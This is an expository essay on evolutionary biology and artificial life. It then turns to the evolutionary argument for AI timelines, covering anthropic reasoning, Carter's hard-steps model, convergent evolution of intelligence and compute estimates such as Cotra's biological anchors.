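The 22 shared instructions are an example of exaptation, the reuse of an existing part for a new function. Stephen Jay Gould and Elisabeth Vrba introduced the term in 1982. The jaw bones that became ear bones are another example, and so is the lens of the eye. Its transparent proteins, the crystallins, are often ordinary enzymes or close relatives of them. In ducks, one of the main lens proteins is also an enzyme that other cells use in producing energy, and the same gene codes for it in both places. Nilsson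 and Pelger's model needs a supply of transparent protein, and the duck's lens shows that an existing enzyme can provide it.

A part with two jobs may be unable to improve at one without getting worse at the other. Gene duplication can remove this conflict. Sometimes a copying error leaves an organism with two copies of a gene. One copy can keep doing the old job while mutations change the other. Most spare copies decay until they do nothing, but a few acquire a new use. People can distinguish red from green because a gene for a light-sensitive pigment duplicated in an ancestor of the apes and Old World monkeys, and the two copies came to respond to different colours.

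Duplication also saves a lot of searching, because a single copying error supplies another copy of a long, working sequence that selection took ages to build. In some Antarctic fish, the gene for an antifreeze protein evolved from the gene for a digestive enzyme, partly through repeated duplication of one short stretch of DNA.

In *Bootstrapping Life-Inspired Machine Intelligence*, Pezzulo and Levin (2026) compare this kind of growth to cooking. Flour, milk and heat make only a few things, but some of these, such as bread and yogurt, can then become ingredients. Ten ingredients make 45 pairs, and twenty make 190. In both cooking and genomes, most of the new pairs will be useless, so adding parts makes useful combinations possible but not easy to find.

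### Self-replicators from random code

Selection needs something that already copies itself, and in Avida a person wrote the first self-copying program. *Computational Life* (Agüera y Arcas, Alakuijala and colleagues, 2024) tested whether such programs would arise without anyone writing them.

Researchers filled a computer's memory with 131,072 random programs, each 64 bytes long, in a very simple programming language. Only 10 of the 256 possible byte values were instructions, including two that copy a byte from one place to another. In each round, or epoch, the computer joined programs in random pairs, ran each pair as one program, and separated them again. Because the instructions could overwrite the programs, running a pair could change both members. The researchers set no goal and gave no rewards.

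In 40 per cent of 1,000 runs, self-replicating programs took over the population within 16,000 epochs. In one run that the researchers traced byte by byte, the first replicator appeared after about 2,350 epochs. Results varied widely with the programming language. In a version of Forth, where a single byte can copy itself, replicators took over in almost every run within 1,000 epochs. In SUBLEQ, a language with only one instruction, the researchers never saw a replicator arise, although replicators they wrote by hand spread easily.

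Agüera y Arcas and colleagues concluded that replicators arose mostly because the programs modified themselves and one another. Replicators took over at least as often when random mutation was switched off. They also didn't seem to be present from the start, since they took over within the first 128 epochs in only 3 of 1,000 runs.

Members of the same team later weakened this conclusion. The 2024 experiment had detected replicators only after they had spread. Knierim, Versari and colleagues (2026), in *BFF*, built a test that recognises a single replicator and counted how many programs each method went through before finding one.

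| Source of the programs | Programs tested before the first replicator (average) |
|---|---|
| Programs that rewrite one another | 5 million |
| Random bytes, all values equally likely | 29 million |
| Random bytes, in the proportions that interacting programs write | 1.7 million |
| Random bytes, half of them instructions | 450,000 |
| The same, with the value 64 counted among the instructions | 94,000 |

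Interaction did about six times better than plain random sampling, but much worse than random sampling from a better mixture of bytes. The latter comparison slightly favors random sampling, because people chose the best mixtures knowing what a replicator needs. (The value 64 helps because a program's partner begins exactly 64 bytes away.) But when Knierim and colleagues limited how far programs could assemble sequences from pieces they had joined earlier, replicators still appeared, though the limit kept them from spreading.

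The first replicator in this world was therefore more like a lucky throw of the coins than like an eye. Luck was enough because a replicator was short enough to turn up in about one in 29 million random programs. But the shortest replicator the team could write in any version of SUBLEQ had 25 bytes. If every byte had to be exactly right, a random search would need about 10⁶⁰ attempts. Many different programs might do the same job, so the true odds are better than that, but probably still hopeless.

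The experiment shows that copying can begin without a designer in some simple worlds. We can infer little from it about how likely life was on Earth, because nobody knows whether early chemistry was more like Forth or SUBLEQ.

### Valleys

Avida's organisms crossed some narrow valleys in the fitness landscape, where they had to go through one harmful mutation to reach a better design. A rough calculation shows that wider valleys are far harder to cross.

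Suppose that a billion asexual organisms would benefit from a pair of mutations, but that the first alone reduces the number of offspring by 1 per cent. Each mutation occurs once in 10⁸ births. Mutation keeps producing the harmful form and selection keeps removing it, so its frequency settles at about

mutation rate ÷ cost = 10⁻⁸ ÷ 0.01 = 10⁻⁶

At any time, about a thousand organisms carry the harmful form, and the second mutation appears in one of their offspring about once in 100,000 generations. If there are two harmful forms in a row, each with the same 1 per cent disadvantage, the frequency of the second is only about 10⁻¹², and the wait for the final mutation is about 100 billion generations.

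In small populations, a harmful form can also become common by chance, through genetic drift. Coyne argues in Why Evolution Is True that experiments and theory have counted against drift as a way across fitness valleys, at least in the role that Gould gave it. A lineage may instead avoid a valley through gene duplication, because the old gene keeps working while its copy passes through useless forms. A change in the environment can also make a harmful form useful.

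Some lineages still seem stuck with inherited flaws. In the vertebrate eye, the nerve fibres run across the front of the retina and leave through a hole in it, which causes a blind spot. An octopus's nerve fibres leave from the back of the retina, so it has no blind spot. Turning the vertebrate retina around would require many parts to change at once, and this hasn't happened in about 500 million years.

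### Artificial worlds that run out of novelty

Life on Earth got past enough of these obstacles to keep producing new kinds of organism for billions of years. Researchers in artificial life call this open-ended evolution. *Characterizing Open-Ended Evolution Through Undecidability Mechanisms in Random Boolean Networks* (2025) describes it as the continuing production of new, adaptive structures with no built-in limit on their diversity or complexity.

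Artificial worlds have mostly failed to do the same. The biologist Thomas Ray built an early and encouraging one, Tierra, around 1990. *Self-replication and Computational Universality* (2025) recounts how the descendants of one hand-written program in Tierra came to include parasites and symbiotic partners. But Agüera y Arcas and colleagues describe Tierra's dynamics as interesting and limited, and some of their own replicators changed over time but stayed broadly similar.

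Recent work suggests that the problem remains. *Exploring Flow-Lenia Universes with a Curiosity-driven AI Scientist* (2025) states that most artificial evolutionary systems reach a plateau of complexity, and *Cultivating Machine Intelligence* (2026) describes an early burst of adaptation followed by stagnation. Both remarks are background to new proposals, and the first relies on a 2019 source, so they are better evidence of what researchers believe than of how the newest systems behave.

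*Modelling the emergence of open-ended cultural evolution* (2025) reports an apparent exception. In its simulation of how technologies develop, complexity passes a threshold under some conditions and then grows until it reaches the simulation's upper limit. However, this is a model of culture, and rising complexity in a model doesn't mean that the population is acquiring new kinds of ability.

The question is harder to settle because researchers disagree about what to measure. *Open Questions about Time and Self-reference in Living Systems* (2025) strictly defines an open-ended system as one that keeps changing in ways a model of its earlier behaviour can't describe, so new examples of a familiar kind don't count. *TerraLingua* (2026), a study of communities of language-model agents, notes that most definitions require researchers to choose in advance what they will measure, although novelty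 may appear elsewhere. A plateau on one measure could therefore hide growth on another. Evolutionary searches in which a language model proposes the changes don't resolve this, because a person usually sets the problem.

One cause of stagnation in the Avida experiment was that the researchers rewarded only nine functions. In the lineage they traced, organisms performed all nine from step 306 onwards, and after that they could gain only by copying themselves more efficiently. In nature, other organisms keep changing what is useful. *Coevolution Drives the Emergence of Complex Traits and Promotes Evolvability* brought some of this into Avida by adding parasites, which infect a host by performing the same logic function that the host uses to take up resources. A host can then benefit from a new function even if the old one worked well. The parasites encouraged complex traits, but that version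 of Avida also had only nine functions.

Population size may also matter. An Avida population had 3,600 members, while the Earth has roughly 10³⁰ bacteria. Some of the plateaus may result from small populations, in which case more computing power would help.

### Parts that adjust to one another

Pezzulo and Levin think that artificial systems also lack the layered structure of organisms, in which the parts at every level (molecules, cells, tissues, organs) maintain themselves and adjust to changes around them. An instruction in Avida does neither. In the traced lineage, losing any one of 35 instructions destroyed EQU.

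Their most striking example bears on Buranyi's question about how the parts of an eye came to fit together. Experimenters have produced tadpoles with eyes on their tails. The optic nerves connect to the spinal cord instead of the brain, yet the tadpoles can use these eyes to learn tasks that depend on light, with no further mutation or selection. In newts, a kidney tubule normally has eight to ten cells around its circumference. When experimenters give the cells extra copies of the genome, the cells grow larger and fewer form the tubule. If the cells are large enough, a single one bends round to make the tube.

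If bodies compensate like this, a mutation that moves or enlarges one part doesn't need matching mutations in all the others. More mutations would then lead to a working animal, and some valleys would narrow or disappear. This may be partly why biological evolution has kept going where artificial evolution has stalled.

The argument has some gaps. The ability to compensate must itself have evolved, presumably from less flexible parts. Pezzulo and Levin also acknowledge that evolution doesn't always lead to greater complexity, so flexible parts can't guarantee it. Levin's laboratory receives funding from a company that wants to develop bio-inspired AI, an approach the paper recommends. The tadpoles and newts show that living bodies can absorb large changes, but they don't show that this ability keeps evolution open-ended. A direct test would compare two artificial worlds of the same size,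 one with self-adjusting parts and one without, to see whether the first keeps producing new abilities after the second has stopped.

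## What human evolution shows about how hard intelligence is to produce

Human evolution shows that intelligence can come from simpler things. In what is called the evolutionary argument, many AI forecasters go further and conclude that engineers, who have the foresight that evolution lacks, can probably produce it too, and fairly soon.

### The argument and its premises

The roboticist Hans Moravec compared intelligence with flight in 1976. Birds, bats and insects showed that things heavier than air could fly long before anyone built an aeroplane. He thought the intelligence of animals should likewise give us "great confidence that we can achieve the same in short order". The philosopher David Chalmers sketched the argument more formally in 2010. He reasoned that evolution produced human intelligence through a mechanical process, and that if evolution can do that, people can probably produce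 human-level AI before long.

Nearly all the weight rests on the "if" sentence, which can mean two quite different things. Shulman and Bostrom (2012), in *How Hard is Artificial Intelligence?*, therefore split the argument in two. They call one version the argument from problem difficulty:

1. Evolution produced human intelligence.
2. If evolution produced human intelligence, then doing so was not extremely hard for evolution.
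3. If it was not extremely hard for evolution, it is not extremely difficult for engineers.
4. If it is not extremely difficult for engineers, they will probably do it before long.

The other version, the argument from evolutionary algorithms, keeps the first two premises and replaces the rest with the claim that computers will soon be fast enough to repeat, within a human timescale, as much selection as our ancestors went through, and that engineers can then get intelligence by simulating evolution. By Shulman and Bostrom's own figures, a straightforward simulation would be out of reach even after another century of steady progress in hardware, so this version depends on how much of the evolutionary process engineers can skip.

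Nobody in this debate disputes premise 1, and Shulman and Bostrom grant premise 4. Premise 3 needs separate support, because evolution produced the housefly, which feeds itself, heals and breeds, and engineers have built nothing like it. Too much faith in engineers makes the argument pointless, because if they can solve problems that were extremely hard for evolution, it no longer matters how hard intelligence was for evolution to produce.

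That leaves premise 2, which both versions need. It looks almost as safe as premise 1, but it isn't.

### What every civilisation would find

Shulman and Bostrom compare two cases. In Non-hard Intelligence, a smooth path of small improvements leads from the simplest nervous systems to human intelligence, so most planets with life eventually get there. In Hard Intelligence, workable designs are so rare that only one living planet in 10¹⁰⁰⁰ does. Hard Intelligence needs an enormous or infinite universe to produce anyone, but cosmologists haven't ruled that out. In both cases, every civilisation that looks into its own past will find that evolution produced it, because the planets where evolution failed to produce intelligence have nobody on them to report the failure.

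This is an observation selection effect, a bias in evidence that occurs because only places that produced observers get observed. It affects only the traits that observers need in order to exist. Observers don't need sonar, so the sonar of bats and dolphins is ordinary evidence of how easily sonar evolves. Suppose we start out giving equal odds to two hypotheses, that sonar evolves on 1 per cent of inhabited planets and that it evolves on all of them. Finding sonar here then makes the second hypothesis 100 times as likely as the first.

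Moravec's comparison with flight therefore omits an important difference. If flight were astronomically difficult to evolve, we would almost certainly see no flying animals, whereas we would find that human intelligence had evolved however difficult that was, because we could not ask the question without it.

### Two rules for reasoning about one's own existence

Philosophers dispute how much we can learn from our own existence, and the two leading answers lead to sharply different conclusions about premise 2. Shulman and Bostrom introduce them with a story called God's Coin Toss. God tosses a fair coin and creates ten people if it lands heads, in rooms numbered 1 to 10, or a thousand if it lands tails, in rooms 1 to 1,000. One of these people knows all this and discovers that her room is among the first ten. How likely should she think it is that the coin landed heads?

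The Self-Sampling Assumption (SSA) tells her to reason as if she were a random sample from all the observers in her reference class, meaning the group she counts herself as belonging to. If the coin landed heads, everybody is in the first ten rooms. If it landed tails, only one person in a hundred is. So

P(heads) = (½ × 1) ÷ (½ × 1 + ½ × 1/100) = 100/101

The Self-Indication Assumption (SIA) adds that an observer should treat her own existence as evidence for hypotheses on which more observers exist, in proportion to their number. Before she learns her room number, she should think tails 100 times as likely as heads, because tails creates 100 times as many people. Learning that her number is low favours heads by the same factor, so the two cancel and she ends up with even odds.

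SSA supports the sceptic. If the reference class is "intelligent beings that evolved", all its members will find that they evolved, whether intelligence is hard or easy to evolve, so the fact that we evolved is no evidence either way. SIA overwhelmingly supports Moravec. If intelligence evolves easily, the universe should contain about 10¹⁰⁰⁰ times as many observers like us, so under SIA we should think easy evolution that many times more likely. Even if all the biological evidence favoured Hard Intelligence by a trillion trillion to one, a believer in SIA should still bet ten billion dollars against a cent that intelligence is not that hard to evolve.

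SIA counts only observers who, like us, live on a planet that took 4.5 billion years to produce them and see no other intelligent life in their galaxy. Few observers would fit that description if intelligence arose quickly everywhere, so SIA favours a middling difficulty over extreme ease. It still gives Hard Intelligence a negligible probability.

Many philosophers distrust SIA because it overrides nearly any amount of evidence. Shulman and Bostrom point out that if we give even a small finite probability to a universe with infinitely many observers like us, SIA forces us to be certain of it. SSA's answers depend on the reference class, and there is no agreed way to choose one. If the woman in the story counts herself only among people who have found a low room number, SSA gives her even odds, not 100/101. SSA also leads to the Doomsday Argument, in which a person's place in the order of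 human births takes the place of the room number. Being among the first hundred billion or so people becomes strong evidence that there will never be vastly more, and so that humanity may not have long left. Several philosophers adopted SIA because it cancels that conclusion.

Under SIA, premise 2 is secure for reasons that have almost nothing to do with biology. Anyone who doubts that argument has to look for features of Earth's history that would differ depending on whether intelligence is easy or hard to evolve, even after accounting for the selection effect. The two main candidates are the dates of evolutionary events and the traits that evolved more than once.

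### Carter's coincidence

In 1983, the physicist Brandon Carter pointed out that humans appeared roughly halfway through the Sun's present phase, which will last about ten billion years in all. The length of that phase depends on nuclear reactions, while the time evolution took to produce us depended on mutation and selection, so there is no obvious reason why the two should be within a factor of two of each other.

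Carter considered three cases. If intelligence typically takes far less time to evolve than the Sun keeps Earth habitable, we should have appeared when the Earth was young. If it typically takes about that long, the match is a coincidence, which he thought unlikely in advance. If it typically takes far longer, most planets never produce intelligent life, and the few that do usually produce it late in their habitable period. This last case predicts our own late appearance, so he accepted it.

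Carter proposed that the delay came from a few hard steps, evolutionary transitions that would be expected to take much longer than a planet stays habitable. His later paper, *Five or six step scenario for evolution?* (Carter, 2007), explains the term with dice. Throwing two sixes in a row is easy with hundreds of throws but hard with only a dozen.

### Deriving the result

Suppose that intelligence requires n hard steps in a fixed order, and that each has a small constant chance of happening per billion years, λ₁ for the first step, λ₂ for the second, and so on. The chance that a single hard step happens within time t is then about λ₁t. For two steps, the chance is about λ₁t × λ₂t ÷ 2. We divide by two because only half of the ways to place two events in the interval put them in the right order. With n steps there are n! possible orders (n × (n − 1) × … × 1), so

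P(all n steps by time t) ≈ λ₁λ₂…λₙ × tⁿ ÷ n!

If intelligence requires n hard steps, the chance that it evolves within time t grows as tⁿ. With five hard steps, a planet that stays habitable twice as long has 32 times the chance. When intelligence does evolve, it tends to do so near the end of the time available.

Now take only the planets that succeed within their habitable window, T. Because each hard step is so unlikely at any moment, no moment in the window is favoured over another. The dates of the steps are scattered like n points that somebody has thrown at random onto a line of length T. The points cut the line into n + 1 gaps, and by symmetry the average length of each gap is

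T ÷ (n + 1)

The last of these gaps runs from the arrival of intelligence to the end of the window.

This second result does not depend on the λs. A step with an expected wait of 20 billion years and a step with an expected wait of 10¹⁰⁰⁰ years take the same time, on average, on planets where both occur. The economist Robin Hanson illustrated this in 1998 with five locks that take on average 0.01, 0.1, 1, 10 and 100 hours to pick by trial and error. If we hear only from people who picked all five within an hour, the two easiest locks will still look easy, but the other three will appear about equally hard, each taking a fifth to a third of an hour. A lock that takes a million years on average would look no different from those three.

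### What Earth's dates allow

The Earth is about 4.5 billion years old. The Sun is slowly growing brighter and, by recent estimates, will make the planet uninhabitable for complex life in about 1.1 billion years. So T is about 5.6 billion years, and the last gap is about 1.1 billion. Setting 5.6 ÷ (n + 1) equal to 1.1 gives n ≈ 4.

Four hard steps would on average fall about 3.4, 2.3 and 1.1 billion years ago, with the last one about now. Biologists date the origin of life to at least 3.5 billion years ago, complex cells with a nucleus to about 1.8 billion, sexual reproduction to at least 1.2 billion, and human language and art to almost the present. This match is weak evidence, because the model predicts a typical scatter of about a billion years in each date, as large as the gaps between steps, so many other lists would have fitted too. Carter once thought there were one or two hard steps,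 because he expected the Earth to stay habitable for another five billion years. When climate models cut that to about one billion, he raised his estimate to between four and eight, with five or six as the best fit.

The dates are more useful for setting an upper limit on the number of hard steps. Among planets that produce intelligence within a window of 5.6 billion years, the fraction that do so within 4.5 billion years, as the Earth did, is (4.5 ÷ 5.6)ⁿ, where n is the number of hard steps. For seven steps this is about 22 per cent, close to the 21 per cent that Hanson calculated with a similar figure. For a hundred steps it is about three in ten billion. So human intelligence almost certainly did not require hundreds of hard steps, unless something else would have ended the window sooner. The dates don't limit how improbable each step was, so they are consistent with a single step that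 succeeds on one planet in 10¹⁰⁰⁰.

### How rare the steps may be

In *The Timing of Evolutionary Transitions Suggests Intelligent Life is Rare* (2021), Snyder-Beattie, Sandberg and colleagues chose a list of evolutionary steps and estimated how long each would be expected to take, rather than assuming that the steps were hard and counting them. In their largest model, the steps were life, complex cells, sex and intelligence.

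They deliberately assumed little about each waiting time at the start, giving equal probability to every factor of ten between about five minutes, roughly the time a bacterium takes to divide, and 10¹⁹ years. They then updated these probabilities on the fossil dates. To correct for the selection effect, they divided the probability of the observed dates by the probability that all the steps would fit into Earth's lifetime.

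A step that took a billion years on Earth almost certainly doesn't have an expected wait of a few million years, but its expected wait could be a trillion years or far more, because the correction makes very long waits about as compatible with the dates as moderately long ones. In the four-step model, only 0.03 per cent of the final probability went to waiting times that would give a planet like Earth more than a 1 per cent chance of producing intelligence. About 89 per cent went to waiting times that would make the chance less than 1 in 10²⁴, or roughly one success among all the stars in the observable universe.

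This result depends heavily on the starting assumption, which gave 82 per cent of the probability to a chance of success below 1 per cent before any dates were considered. Since the dates can't distinguish a long wait from an absurdly long one, the figure of 10¹⁹ years at the top of the range largely determines how extreme the answer is. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues acknowledge this, and calculate that in a three-step model, every expected wait would have to be capped at about 40 billion years to leave even a tenth of the probability on a success rate above 10 per cent. They think such a cap unreasonable, given how little anyone knows about the origin of life. That seems right, but it means that the one-in-10²⁴ figure mostly reflects our ignorance. The firmer finding is that Earth's dates do not show that the steps were easy. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues also acknowledge that their conclusion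 reverses if one adopts SIA.

### Whether there were any hard steps

Carter found it hard to think of any reason why our arrival would have been greatly delayed if intelligence evolves quickly. In *A reassessment of the "hard-steps" model for the evolution of intelligent life*, Mills, Macalady and colleagues (2024) reply that earth scientists can easily think of one, because the planet was unfit for humans for most of its history.

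The main example is oxygen. The highest permanent human settlements suggest that people need at least 53 to 59 per cent of today's oxygen level. The atmosphere has reliably held that much only for the last 400 million years or so, so humans could not have lived in the first 91 per cent of Earth's history, however easily intelligence evolves. Complex cells and animals need far less oxygen, but they probably could not have arisen before oxygen's first lasting rise, between 2.4 and 2.2 billion years ago. On this account, each transition came when the environment first permitted it or reasonably soon afterwards.

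The usual candidates for hard steps each seem to have happened only once, which defenders of the idea can cite in its favour. Mills and colleagues, who work with a list of five (life, oxygen-producing photosynthesis, complex cells, animals and *Homo sapiens*), argue that a unique event need not be an improbable one, since other instances may have died out without trace. Biologists long believed that a complex cell had permanently incorporated a photosynthetic bacterium only once, more than a billion years ago, in the ancestor of algae and plants. Then they recognised that an amoeba called *Paulinella* had done much the same with a different bacterium around 100 million years ago. Only three photosynthetic species of *Paulinella* are known, and we would not know about them if they had lived and died out a billion years ago.

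The first lineage to make a transition may also take up all the room, leaving later ones no chance to get established, or it may destroy the conditions that made the transition possible. Life probably began when the air had no oxygen, and living things made a second beginning much less likely by adding oxygen to the air.

These are good reasons not to treat uniqueness as proof of improbability, but they don't show that any of the five steps was probable. Mills and colleagues say they have not refuted the hard-steps model. They offer an alternative and a way to test it. If there were no hard steps, telescopes should find oxygen-rich atmospheres on many Earth-like planets that are old enough.

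Two earlier works partly answer them. Carter had already considered the late arrival of oxygen and, following the palaeontologist William Schopf, explained it as a by-product of a hard step. In this account, sex sped up evolution, the new variety of organisms buried more carbon, and this left more oxygen in the air. Oxygen then determines the timing, but only because life had already passed a hard step. Mills and colleagues cite models in which the rise of oxygen was only a matter of time once photosynthesis existed. But they accept that if the rise was unlikely, geological hard steps would replace biological ones.

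Snyder-Beattie and colleagues tested a model in which the last two transitions were impossible until oxygen was plentiful. Short waiting times became much more probable, but there was still a more than 60 per cent probability that waiting times were so long that intelligence would have less than one chance in 10¹² of evolving on a given planet.

A late rise in oxygen removes much of the evidence for recent hard steps, but it doesn't show that there were none. Suppose the window for intelligence opened 400 million years ago and will close in 1.1 billion years. It is then 1.5 billion years long, and we arrived a little over a quarter of the way through. Setting the gap formula, 1.5 ÷ (n + 1), equal to 1.1 gives n ≈ 0.4, so the dates no longer suggest any hard step since oxygen rose. But they don't exclude one, since even with a single hard step, intelligence would arrive this early on about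 27 per cent of the planets where it evolves before the window closes.

### Which steps matter to an engineer

Most of this argument is about life on other planets, and much of it has little to do with AI. The genetic code, complex cells and sex may have needed astronomical luck to evolve. If so, intelligent life is probably rare in the universe, but engineers don't need any of these things to build AI. For AI, premise 2 has to hold mainly for the evolution from the first nervous systems to humans, which took roughly the last 600 million years.

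Shulman and Bostrom, however, mention the computer scientist Eric Baum's view that some of the relevant progress came earlier, in the way genomes are organised. In a well-organised genome, random changes often produce something workable. That would matter to anyone trying to evolve AI, though less to someone training a neural network by gradient descent.

### Intelligence that evolved more than once

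For the period since nervous systems appeared, convergent evolution gives better evidence than dates. Convergent evolution is the independent appearance of similar traits in separate lineages. The selection effect guarantees that every ability our ancestors needed evolved at least once, in our own ancestors, but it doesn't guarantee that any ability evolved again in another lineage. When a trait did evolve again, that is therefore evidence that it is not too hard to evolve. If an ability had an expected wait of 100 billion years, a given second lineage would have about a 0.5% chance of acquiring it within 500 million years.

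The most distant case is the octopus. Our last common ancestor with it was a tiny wormlike creature with an extremely primitive nervous system, which lived at least 560 million years ago. Octopuses still have good memories, use tools and signal to one another visually. Crows and ravens, whose lineage split from ours about 300 million years ago, make tools too. Without training, a crow named Betty bent a straight wire into a hook to pull up a bucket of food. Elephants, whose lineage split from ours about 100 million years ago, use tools and seem to recognise themselves in mirrors. Moravec relied heavily on cases like these.

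If birds and mammals inherited the brain circuits for intelligence from a common ancestor, they count as one instance of intelligence evolving, not two. Neuroscientists argued for decades about whether they did. In the 1960s Harvey Karten found that a region of the bird brain called the dorsal ventricular ridge has circuits much like those of the mammalian neocortex, the layered outer part of the brain that people use for language and reasoning. He concluded that both came from the same ancestor. Luis Puelles later compared embryos and found that the two regions grow from different parts of the pallium, a brain area that all vertebrates have, and concluded that they had evolved separately.

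Quanta Magazine's *Intelligence Evolved at Least Twice in Vertebrate Animals* describes three studies, published in *Science* in February 2025, that combined the two methods. The first two used single-cell RNA sequencing, which identifies cell types by their active genes.

- Fernando García-Moreno's team followed cells in the pallium of chickens, mice and geckos through several stages of embryonic growth, recording when each type of neuron formed and where it ended up. The finished circuits of birds and mammals looked remarkably alike, but they developed at different times, in a different order and in different regions.
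- Bastienne Zaremba and her colleagues made a detailed atlas of cells in the bird pallium and compared it with the lizard and mouse pallium. Birds and mammals had built similar circuits out of different kinds of neuron. In birds, neurons that started in different regions could also mature into the same type.
- Nikolai Hecker and Niklas Kempynck used deep learning to compare stretches of DNA that influence how these regions develop. Mice, chickens and humans shared some of them.

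The first two studies are strong evidence that birds and mammals evolved complex circuits separately, but the third shows that they did not start from nothing. Inhibitory neurons, which dampen the signals of other neurons, are also much the same in both groups, probably because both inherited them from a common ancestor. Specialists disagree about who was right in the old debate. Quanta Magazine quotes one neuroscientist who thinks Puelles was right, another who thinks the results are closer to Karten's ideas, and García-Moreno, who says both were right.

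For premise 2, the similarity of the finished circuits matters as much as their separate origins. If two lineages reached nearly the same arrangement by different routes, then finding a good design probably doesn't require a lucky search. Maria Tosches, who studies the development of vertebrate brains, thinks there are only a few ways to build an intelligent brain, at least in vertebrates. Octopus brains are also made of neurons but otherwise look nothing like ours, so there seem to be more ways outside the vertebrates.

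### What shared ancestry can hide

Octopuses, crows and people all inherited neurons, which Shulman and Bostrom take to have evolved only once. (Some biologists think that comb jellies evolved theirs separately.) If the first nervous systems required luck, all three lineages benefited from it. The common ancestor might also have had some less visible feature that took luck to evolve. Eyes have evolved in dozens of lineages, which may overstate how easily they evolve. Shulman and Bostrom point out that all these eyes use light-sensitive proteins called opsins and some of the same regulatory genes, which the common ancestor already had.

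Lineages on the same planet are also affected by the same accidents. The asteroid that killed off most of the dinosaurs 66 million years ago may have opened the way for both clever birds and clever mammals. If so, the success of the two groups since then is less independent than the evolution of their brain circuits.

An animal that behaves intelligently may use methods that can't be extended much further. Chess programs beat every human player with methods that are of little use for anything else. An octopus is far more versatile than a chess program, but nobody knows whether its kind of brain could have led to anything like science.

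In a set of slides on the same problem, Shulman lists three ways that someone who accepts SSA could interpret animal intelligence. The first is that human-level intelligence may evolve fairly easily from a flatworm-like start. The second is that the common ancestor's nervous system may have been unusually easy to extend, by luck that the selection effect hides. The third is that the step from an ape, a crow or an octopus to a human may be the hard one. The timing of human evolution does little to settle whether the third is right. Shulman and Bostrom infer from the hard-steps model that at most one hard step is likely to have occurred in the 6 million years since our line separated from the chimpanzees', but a single hard step would be enough to make the third interpretation correct.

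As far as anyone knows, human-level intelligence has evolved only once. We would expect this if the step from the intelligence of a crow or an elephant to ours was hard, but quite possibly also if it was easy, because the first species to make that step may prevent others from following. People have driven many animals to extinction and are now the dominant tool-users. Mills and colleagues add that human-level intelligence may have evolved several times among our close relatives, and that our own species may have eliminated the others, though researchers still debate whether it did so to the Neanderthals.

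## Estimating the computing cost of AI from evolution

Even if evolution needed no unusual luck to produce intelligence, repeating its work on computers might take more computing power than anyone could ever afford. Estimates of the amount needed usually start from animal nervous systems, because people can roughly count the neurons and guess how much computation each one performs.

### Simulating a billion years of nervous systems

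Shulman and Bostrom estimated how fast a computer would have to be to repeat the evolution of nervous systems in one year. They left out earlier evolution because engineers have electricity and don't need to reinvent the chemistry that powers a cell. They also counted neurons instead of animals. Most of the computation in an evolutionary search usually goes into testing the candidates, and testing a brain probably means simulating it while it develops, learns and thinks.

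About 10¹⁹ insects are alive today. If each has as many neurons as a fruit fly, about 10⁵, they have 10²⁴ neurons in total. That is probably too high, since most of the smaller insects may have only a few thousand neurons each. Shulman and Bostrom multiplied the figure by ten to allow for all other animals, which gives 10²⁵. Humans barely affect the total, since before farming there were fewer than 10⁷ people, with fewer than 10¹⁸ neurons altogether.

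Fitting a billion years into one means running everything a billion times faster than life, so

speed needed = 10²⁵ neurons × FLOPS per neuron × 10⁹

The middle term depends on how much detail the simulation needs, which nobody knows. The total computation is the speed multiplied by the 3.15 × 10⁷ seconds in a year, and it would be the same for a longer, slower run.

| How the simulation treats neurons | FLOPS per neuron | Speed needed (FLOPS) | Total (FLOP) |
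|---|---|---|---|
| Whole groups of neurons at once | 1 to 10 | 10³⁴ to 10³⁵ | 3 × 10⁴¹ to 3 × 10⁴² |
| Very simple model of each neuron | 1,000 | 10³⁷ | 3 × 10⁴⁴ |
| Realistic electrical behaviour | 1.2 million | 10⁴⁰ | 4 × 10⁴⁷ |
| Many separate compartments per neuron | 10⁹ to 10¹⁰ | 10⁴³ to 10⁴⁴ | 4 × 10⁵⁰ to 4 × 10⁵¹ |

Shulman and Bostrom gave a range of 10³¹ to 10⁴⁴ FLOPS. The upper end matches their inputs, but the lower end is a thousand times too low. Reaching 10³¹ would require simulating each neuron with 0.001 FLOPS, or one operation every 17 minutes. Perhaps they twice applied the thousandfold reduction from simulating neurons in groups.

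The slip affects their conclusion that a century of hardware progress would not be enough. The fastest supercomputer at the time, Japan's K computer, ran at 10¹⁶ FLOPS, and ordinary computers were becoming ten times as powerful every 6.7 years. A century at that rate gives about fifteen tenfold increases, which would just about reach the uncorrected figure of 10³¹ but fall a thousandfold short of the corrected 10³⁴. Their conclusion therefore holds only with the corrected figure.

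### Cotra's biological anchors

In 2020 the grant-making organisation Open Philanthropy wanted to know when AI might transform the economy. Its researcher Ajeya Cotra estimated how much computation it would take to train "transformative AI" with the methods of the day. She used the term to mean, roughly, AI that could make the economy grow ten times as fast. *Forecasting TAI with biological anchors* (Cotra, 2020) compares six estimates, each based on a biological quantity.

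The evolution anchor is the total computation in all animal brains since the first neurons. Cotra reasoned that the average ancestor over this period was tiny, and used nematode worms as a stand-in. About 10²¹ nematodes are alive at any time, and she guessed that each performs 10⁴ FLOPS:

10²¹ worms × 10⁴ FLOPS × 10¹⁶ seconds = 10⁴¹ FLOP

Adding people to the estimate would make little difference. Seven billion human brains at 10¹⁵ FLOPS each come to 7 × 10²⁴ FLOPS, a little less than the worms' total, and people did not exist for most of the period.

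Cotra's result is close to the lowest total in the table above, but the two estimates don't really confirm each other. If simulating each insect neuron with a very simple model takes 1,000 FLOPS, the 10²⁵ neurons in Shulman and Bostrom's count require a thousand times as much computation per second as Cotra's worms.

The lifetime anchor equates the computation needed to train an AI with the computation one human brain performs while growing up and learning. A brain running at 10¹⁵ FLOPS for 10⁹ seconds, about 32 years, performs 10²⁴ FLOP. Cotra thought this much too low for a machine and raised it about a thousandfold. GPT-3 was trained on as much text as a person could read in about a hundred such lifetimes, and AlphaStar, DeepMind's system for playing the video game StarCraft, was trained on 10,000 lifetimes of play. Babies may also be born with a grasp of faces, objects and language that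 a machine would have to learn.

For the genome anchor, she started from the 750 million bytes of information in the human genome. Evolution searched among compact genomes, not among all possible ways to wire a brain, so a training run might need to find only about that many numbers. But evolution took roughly a lifetime to test each candidate. Cotra assumed trials of about five years of experience and a model that runs at 10¹⁶ FLOPS, ten times her figure for the brain. With one trial per parameter, this comes to

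10¹⁶ FLOPS × 1.6 × 10⁸ seconds × 7.5 × 10⁸ trials ≈ 10³³ FLOP

which is close to her median of 3 × 10³³.

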